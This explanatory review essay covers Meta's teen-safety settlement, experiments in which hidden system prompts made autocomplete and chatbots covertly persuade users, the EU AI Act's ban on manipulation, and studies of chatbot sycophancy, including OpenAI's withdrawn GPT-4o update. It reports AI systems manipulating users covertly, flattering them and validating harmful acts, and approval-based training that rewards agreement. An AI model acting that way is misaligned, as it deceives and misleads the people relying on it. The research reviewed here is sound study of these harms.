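The change to the ranking is the weakest, because a teenager or parent has to ask for it. As on X, most users will probably keep the default, and a girl who switches will still see the fitness models she already follows. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features Not the Engine* welcomes the changes but argues that protections can't keep up with what companies are building if they are won one company and one feature at a time.

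The evidence for hiding likes is also weaker than the publicity suggests. *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, says visible likes and beauty filters are "consistently linked" to poor mental health. But Meta had tested hiding likes years earlier in Project Daisy, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the test had not improved teenagers' well-being. Meta says it already barred teenagers from using filters that imitate surgery, so only the rule on make-up filters is new.

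The time limit has better support, but the students in the trial by Thai and colleagues were allowed an hour for all social media. The settlement allows two hours for Meta's apps alone. Meta warns that teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another, much as some adults with a chronological feed did in 2020.

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the main outside test of Meta's earlier protections, judged only eight of the 47 Instagram safety features tested to be fully effective. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, carried out the tests with four nonprofit groups. AP's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025) quotes their description of the measures as "woefully ineffective". Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools. The testers checked whether each feature worked as Meta had promised, not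 whether teenagers felt any better.

The new settings are too recent for either kind of test. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the court has approved the settlement, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) reports that Meta has four to six months to introduce most of the protections. An independent auditor will then report to the states for five years. Virginia expects the auditor to assess whether the features work, while Meta's announcement mentions only compliance. Meta must also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. The foundation could finally test how the ranking affects the way teenagers see their bodies if it persuaded Meta to vary the default feed at random among those who agree to take part,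 and asked them about their bodies before and after.

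## Writing assistants and chatbots that quietly take a side

A chatbot or writing assistant produces the words itself, whereas Instagram's recommender can only choose among pictures and videos that people have posted. A company could therefore make a chatbot or writing assistant favour one side of a political question. The simplest way is to change the system prompt, the written instructions that the LLM receives with each conversation and that users normally don't see.

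Two recent projects tested covert persuasion by LLMs, in which the attempt to change people's minds is hidden, and their results look contradictory. Biased autocomplete moved people's opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale in a single sitting, while a biased chatbot moved them by about a twentieth of a point in eight weeks.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

The autocomplete research began with Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post for an imitation Reddit page on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word by pressing the tab key.

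The researchers used a hidden prompt to make the assistant argue that social media was good for society with one group of writers, and bad with another. The assistant tended to adopt a writer's view if she argued strongly for the opposite side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before her latest sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each version of the assistant shifted opinions towards its side by about 0.2 standard deviations. However, the researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced the answers.

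*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote with an assistant that favoured such tests, another wrote alone, and a third read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

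In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People's opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not.

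Few people noticed. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them.

All these assistants were far more one-sided than an ordinary product would be. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full-sentence suggestions supported the assigned view. The experiments therefore show what a company could do on purpose, or what might happen if a model had a very strong accidental slant, but not that everyday email autocomplete is changing opinions now.

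### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan about three possible explanations, all involving the act of writing. For example, a woman who is unsure about school tests might write, with the assistant's help, that they reward talent wherever it is found.

- She may feel uncomfortable at having written something she doesn't quite believe, and adjust her opinion to match. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance.
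- She may infer her opinion from what she did. According to self-perception theory, people with no firm view look at their own behaviour to work out what they think, much as an observer would.
- The suggestions may bring arguments for testing to mind just as she is looking for something to say, so that she thinks of fewer arguments against it. This is called biased scanning.

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted. This weakens the first two explanations but doesn't rule them out, because someone can reject a suggestion and then make the same point in her own words. The finding fits biased scanning well, since reading a suggestion is enough to bring an argument to mind.

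A simpler explanation is that people learned something from the arguments. Reading the same arguments as a list worked less well, but that doesn't rule this explanation out, because the list came before the writing. The suggestions appeared as people wrote, one at a time and fitted to the current sentence, so the assistant's advantage could come from better timing or closer attention, without any self-persuasion. Researchers could test this by showing the suggestions in the same way to people who are reading an essay instead of writing one.

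The second experiment also tested warnings that the assistant was biased, which some participants received before writing and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning detectably reduced the shift, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. With 1,097 people split across four topics and several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the warnings clearly didn't eliminate the shift.

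Biased scanning would explain this failure too. A warning gives the writer a reason to distrust the suggestions, but not the opposing arguments she would otherwise have thought of. If so, writing down one's own view before turning the assistant on should help. Mor Naaman, who led the research team, told Science News that he does this himself, but nobody has yet tested whether it works.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

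Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image tools, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

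The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. In the covert group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of UBI, whether they supported or opposed it. It could do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

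Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. The result counts as significant because the researchers had planned to test for movement in that direction only. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time. The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

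The covert chatbot seldom had an opening to mention UBI. After five weeks, the topic had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added a story about the economy to every participant's daily news digest and, a week later, put suggested economic topics on the home page. These additions created more openings, and they didn't bias the comparison because they were identical in all groups. Even so, only 60% of the group had encountered UBI by the end, and it came up in about 3.4% of their conversations.

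Some of those mentions were also weak. The chatbot often praised UBI before criticising it, because arguments against it were harder to work into a conversation. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

### Why one worked and the other barely did

Covert persuasion isn't necessarily weak. In a pilot before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, a hidden instruction had the chatbot argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other half got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. That effect was five times as large as the one in the UBI experiment, which used the same service and many of the same people, though the pilot wasn't preregistered. The most obvious difference is that everyone in the pilot had been asked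 to talk about the subject.

The autocomplete experiments also guaranteed that the subject came up, since participants had to write about it.

| Experiment | Was the topic guaranteed? | Shift in SD | Shift on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, Jakesch and colleagues | Yes | About 0.2 | |
| Autocomplete, Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Yes | | Nearly 0.5 |
| Covert chatbot, social media | Yes | 0.17 | |
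| Covert chatbot, UBI | No | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| One openly persuasive conversation, UBI | Yes | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The topics and questions differ, so the table allows only rough comparisons.

Covert influence therefore depends heavily on what people use a tool for. In an invented example, a biased assistant shifts the views of anyone who writes about a policy by 0.2 SD. On a site for writing to members of parliament, where 90% of users write about policy, the average shift is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 SD. In an email program where 2% of users do so, the same assistant produces an average shift of 0.004 SD.

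Like the email program, general chatbots are used mostly for things other than politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. A company could have its chatbot raise politics unprompted, but people would be more likely to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, started to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it.

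But rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that argued the assigned side. If the instruction affected only people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 SD, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for UBI had more than twice as many of these conversations as people with few openings, yet they were no more persuaded.

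One likely reason is that the covert chatbot said so little about UBI. In a typical conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A biased writing assistant has many more chances to influence the writer, because it can offer an argument whenever they pause.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions right after it, whereas the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to mention UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those the message reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure. That analysis was exploratory, and these people may differ from the rest. Participants could also tell that the open conversation was meant to change their minds, so some may have given the answer they thought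 the researchers wanted.

Nobody knows how long the 0.36 SD effect lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In the social-media pilot, the shift fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine. If the open conversation's effect faded at a similar rate, the advantage of overt persuasion would be much smaller after a couple of months than on the day of the conversation.

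### Arguing with an AI

People can partly protect themselves by discounting an AI that disagrees with them. In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Thirty per cent of them noticed that the suggestions were one-sided, compared with 10% of people who agreed with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that LLMs persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased.

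But an AI can persuade people even when they see that it has an agenda. Participants rated the open conversation about UBI as much more of an attempt to persuade them than a conversation about autumn (by 1.55 SD), yet it still changed their minds.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers a possible reason. In a series of experiments by Tomaino and Jung, participants talked with an AI whose task was to change their minds. Those who believed they were talking to a person argued back, often beginning sentences with "but" or "however". Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were more persuaded. When people argue, they come up with reasons for the view they already hold, which strengthens it. Tomaino thinks people argue less with an AI because they assume it can't be persuaded, so there is no satisfaction in trying.

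Several variations of the experiment support this explanation. Participants argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could change its mind or gave them the goal of persuading it, and the AI then lost much of its advantage over a human source. The advantage also disappeared when participants received a single message that they couldn't answer. The assumption that an AI won't change its mind is often wrong, since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

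These results fit well with biased scanning. In both cases, people are easier to persuade when they produce fewer arguments of their own, either because the assistant supplies the next sentence or because arguing seems pointless. A writing tool could therefore prompt writers for their best objection before it suggests anything. That might work better than a warning, though it would make the tool slower and more annoying to use.

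### Small effects and large numbers of users

Popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so even an effect of 0.034 standard deviations might matter in an election. Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions, on a universal basic income of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot. Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

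If a state has 7 million voters and half of them use the same company's chatbot, a change of 1 percentage point among these users comes to 35,000 votes. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania", so the number is large enough to worry about. But the experiment's estimate is very uncertain. At the upper end of the interval, the change would be about 130,000 votes, and at the lower end the persuasion would have backfired.

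There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in a real election. The researchers chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, whereas most voters already know which party they prefer. They also paid participants to keep chatting and added features to create openings. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably those most interested in it, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. The effect would have to last until polling day.

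On the other hand, the instruction was deliberately restrained. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, feed it biased sources or give it a broad political slant instead of a single cause. Ordinary campaigns also compete, so their effects partly cancel out. But a slant in a dominant chatbot would push all its users the same way, with no rival message in the conversation.

Companies would risk losing customers, though perhaps not many. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (by 0.11 SD each). They trusted it as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. They knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion, so ordinary users might notice even less.

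Overall, the evidence gives little support to the idea that a hidden instruction could easily sway an electorate. There is more reason to worry about tools that people use specifically to write or ask about politics, and about elections close enough for very small effects to matter.

### A shift in values that nobody requested

A chatbot may also influence people when nobody has told it to take a side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between taking a better job in another city and staying with their partner. Participants gave advice on three dilemmas, and after each they rated how important various values were to them.

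For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The system prompt described the chatbot as a "thinking partner" and told it not to promote any values or recommend a choice. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The main outcome was the difference between two averages on a six-point scale:

personal focus = importance of personal values − importance of social values

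Personal values include achievement and independence, and social values include tradition and caring for others. Both come from Schwartz's list of values, which Epstein and colleagues also used to study X. Someone who rates personal values at 4.0 and social values at 4.4 scores −0.4, which is roughly where participants started.

Personal focus rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) more among participants who had the conversation than among those who read the summary. All three chatbots had similar effects. Most of the change came from higher ratings for success and status, and concern for other people did not fall much. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everybody handled without AI.

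A shift that brief could still matter if it occurs while someone is deciding whether to take the job. But the researchers didn't score which option people's advice favoured, so it is unclear whether the shift changed their recommendations. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, and nobody had a similar conversation with a human. Talking through a dilemma at length might make anyone think more about what the person facing it stands to gain. Rahman and colleagues suspect the chatbots emphasised individualistic Western values, which is plausible but untested.

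A chatbot's influence can last longer when it is designed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot meant to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation by AI. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

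1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its objective or its effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or a group.
3. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, both rules address covert influence and its effect on people's ability to think for themselves.

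The thresholds leave much influence legal. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples that the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm, including companion chatbots designed to be engaging without manipulation or deception, and even a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Personalised advertising isn't inherently manipulative if it complies with other laws.

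The Act didn't apply to the covert UBI chatbot, which was part of a consented study in the United States. If a company gave a chatbot the same secret instruction in Europe, it would probably meet the first condition, because its purpose would be hidden from users. The second is less certain, because a small change in a survey answer is hardly a material distortion of behaviour. But the company's objective can be enough to meet it, so a plan to change votes might count even if it failed. The third condition would be the hardest to establish, because a regulator would have to argue that nudging people's views on a welfare policy, or changing a few votes, was significant harm.

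An accidental slant in autocomplete is harder still to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. But users can see the suggestions, so they are not obviously subliminal or deceptive, even though most people don't notice the bias. The temporary shift in values would almost certainly fall outside the ban. The law seems better suited to a system that badly harms particular people than to one that slightly influences millions, although the words "a group" in the second condition may allow it to cover some cases of widespread influence.

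National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament had approved changes to simplify the Act while keeping its main provisions and adding a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to its *AI Act* (2026).

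To enforce the ban, authorities first have to detect the manipulation. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so outsiders can look for manipulation by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. In their experiment, the covert chatbot mentioned UBI in 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. An auditor who held 40 such conversations would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.89⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99).

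An auditor would need to know which topic to look for and how often an unbiased chatbot would mention it. Which side the covert chatbot supported also depended on each user's earlier opinion, so an auditor with a new account might see nothing unusual, or might see arguments for both sides and conclude that the chatbot was balanced. Audits would need test accounts with different histories and opinions, and would be more reliable if regulators could also inspect the system prompt.

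## Chatbots as confidants: flattery, self-judgement and reliance

The covert chatbot in the UBI experiment argued against its users' opinions, but a chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them too readily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

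OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, it attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

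### How training on approval rewards agreement

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose that the score combines a reply's quality with the chance that the user will like it:

score = w × quality + (1 − w) × approval

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's birthday dinner to watch a football match and asks whether he did anything wrong. The model generates two replies.

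| Reply | Quality | Approval | Score if w = 0.8 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests that he apologise | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Assures him that he needed the rest | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Training favours the honest reply when quality counts for 80% of the score, but it favours the reassuring one once approval counts for more than about 43%. The same small adjustment, repeated over many conversations, is enough to make reassurance the model's usual response, even if nobody instructs it to flatter people.

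The man's rating also comes too early to reflect what happens when he next sees his sister. Such ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can give a thumbs-up to an answer that is merely pleasant as well as to a good one.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness, because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.

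### How often chatbots take the user's side

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but ordinary models also tend to side with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for social sycophancy, their term for affirming the user's actions or self-image rather than only agreeing with a claim. A chatbot can flatter a user this way even while contradicting her, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with the assurance that she did what was right for her.

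For each model, the researchers calculated how often it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

| What users described | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
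| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal acts | no comparison | 47% |

The study's best-known finding, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, refers to a gap of 49 percentage points. In relative terms, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did on the advice questions.

The 87% figure covers only replies that took a clear position. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to the advice questions, so roughly a quarter of all replies were explicit endorsements. Neutral replies may also be harmful, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read them as approval.

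The flattery can also be hard to recognise. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It never told the user that the deception was right, but it excused the deception in a measured, rather academic tone that reads like analysis.

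The Reddit comparison needs some care. The posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The human figure is 0% because the researchers picked only posts where the vote went against the poster. A model with more lenient standards than Reddit's would therefore look sycophantic on these posts, even if it was equally lenient towards everyone.

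Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a broader objection in a letter to the journal *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng doubted that highly rated online comments capture how people deal with each other in real life, where they flatter each other too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different things from each. They chose judges with no stake in the quarrel because many users see AI as a neutral outsider. They also got similar results with paid online workers instead of Reddit users. It is still unclear how chatbots compare with close friends, who might well be just as indulgent.

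### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users who had found them at fault. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The endorsing chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models did.

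Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the differences in points between those who were flattered and those who were criticised.

| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" author | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
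| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Sense of being right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The points are more informative than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the same scale had run from 0 to 6, the 25% increase would have been about 33%. Flattery also affected the messages people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

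The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Neither change significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

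Participants also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% better in quality and trusting their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering AI again. According to Stanford University, they considered the flattering and non-flattering AI equally objective. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

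The effects were smaller for people's own quarrels, perhaps because it is easier to change your mind about a situation you have only imagined. The third experiment was more realistic because it used these real quarrels, but unlike in the other experiments, no outsider had judged who was to blame. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the chatbot that did not criticise them gave the better advice.

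A larger problem is that all three experiments compared flattery with criticism, and none included people who had received no advice. In the third, the average sense of being right was about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. If people would have rated themselves at 5.2 without any chatbot, then flattery had no effect and criticism made them less sure they were right. If they would have said 4.2, the whole difference came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. Their results show that a chatbot's attitude has a large effect on people in a quarrel, but not that people would have been more willing to apologise without the chatbot.

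### Political opinions and self-assessment

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Some participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others with one that questioned them. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026).

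Flattery made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while disagreement had the opposite effect. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot were also more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the flattering chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. In the third experiment, the researchers separated facts from validation and found that one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the more extreme opinions, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. So a chatbot that stopped complimenting users but still selected facts that suit them might be less pleasant to use without being much less misleading.

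The main dissent comes from the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or which public policies to support. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

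The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than deciding alone.

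Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something from the chatbot and allow for its bias. In a simplified version of their argument, the chatbot's message is the truth plus a slant, and the user subtracts the slant she expects:

error = actual slant − expected slant

A user who expects the chatbot to exaggerate in her favour by 2 points isn't misled when it does, but if it exaggerates by 4, her judgement will be off by 2. This would explain why the extra sycophancy had an effect, and why people who rarely used AI benefited less from the ordinary chatbot.

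The two sets of results can both be right. A chatbot can supply useful facts about investments or probability, and a user who hears mostly supporting arguments may still hear one she had missed. In a quarrel, the chatbot receives only the user's account, and the most important thing missing is how the other person saw it. The users in Cheng's experiments also didn't seem to expect a slant, since they considered the flattering AI as objective as the critical one. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are therefore good evidence against the fear that sycophantic advice generally makes decisions worse, but little evidence about its effect on family arguments.

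### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Each of these experiments lasted a single session, whereas people may confide in a chatbot for months. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that some effects appear only over months, although people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran one of the longer trials, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking sides. The researchers chose topics where validation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

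By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than for people who used the neutral chatbot, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers' explanation is that friends seem less understanding when compared with a chatbot that always seems to understand. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them (by 0.18 SD), and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

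In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that people may carry habits from effortless, consequence-free chats with AI into conversations with other humans, which they call "norm leakage". The hypothesis is about repeated use, but the evidence so far concerns short-term effects.

The trial also didn't find some of the harms that single-session experiments had suggested. Compared with the neutral chatbot, three weeks of flattery didn't make people less intellectually humble or significantly more likely to rate themselves above average. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

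This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, and Cheng is one of Ibrahim's co-authors. Much of the difference probably arises because Ibrahim's study compared flattery with neutrality, while Cheng's compared it with criticism. The questions also differed, since someone can blame a friend no more than before and still feel less inclined to apologise. The evidence that flattery makes people more self-righteous is weaker than the first experiments suggested, but it is too early to dismiss it.

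### Choosing an AI to confide in

A chatbot can become someone's confidant without being especially sycophantic. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two-thirds chose the AI, mostly because they expected it to be less judgemental. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The two experiments used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6.

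Earlier studies found that people rate AI's supportive messages more highly than humans' messages. In this study, that was broadly true only of people who had wanted an AI. Among them, those who got an AI rated its empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human rated the human's, and were 1.22 points more satisfied. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI were slightly more satisfied, but they didn't find it significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. LLM ratings showed no difference in empathy between the AI's replies to the two groups, so the gap seems to come from how people received them.

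Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared whether people had first chosen an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues call such choices path-dependent, meaning one experience makes people more likely to choose the same kind of partner again.

The initial choices suggest that most of the gap came from people discovering that a human stranger was less judgemental than they had feared. Among those who talked to a human, the share who wanted an AI fell from 62.2% by about 17 percentage points after five minutes of conversation. Among those who talked to an AI, it rose from 67.7% by only about 2 points. These changes are rough because the two questions weren't worded identically. Still, people may have been avoiding others because they overestimated how much they would be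 judged.

The researchers found a clearer shift towards AI in a 28-day study carried out with OpenAI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, they said whether they would discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would do so with a human.

| Conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
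|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who discussed non-personal topics used ChatGPT just as regularly, so familiarity alone can't explain the change. The groups differed somewhat at the start despite random assignment, but the effect of personal conversations remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Only the group that had personal conversations showed a statistically clear fall in choosing a human. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI afterwards, though the chatbot may have offered more validation to people who were already confiding in it.

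The study has two important limits. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the conditions for the analysis, which included regular use, so the results describe people willing to keep talking to a chatbot. The researchers also asked people whom they would confide in, but didn't observe whom they did. Even in the personal group, nearly three-quarters said they would choose a human.

### When is the change a harm?

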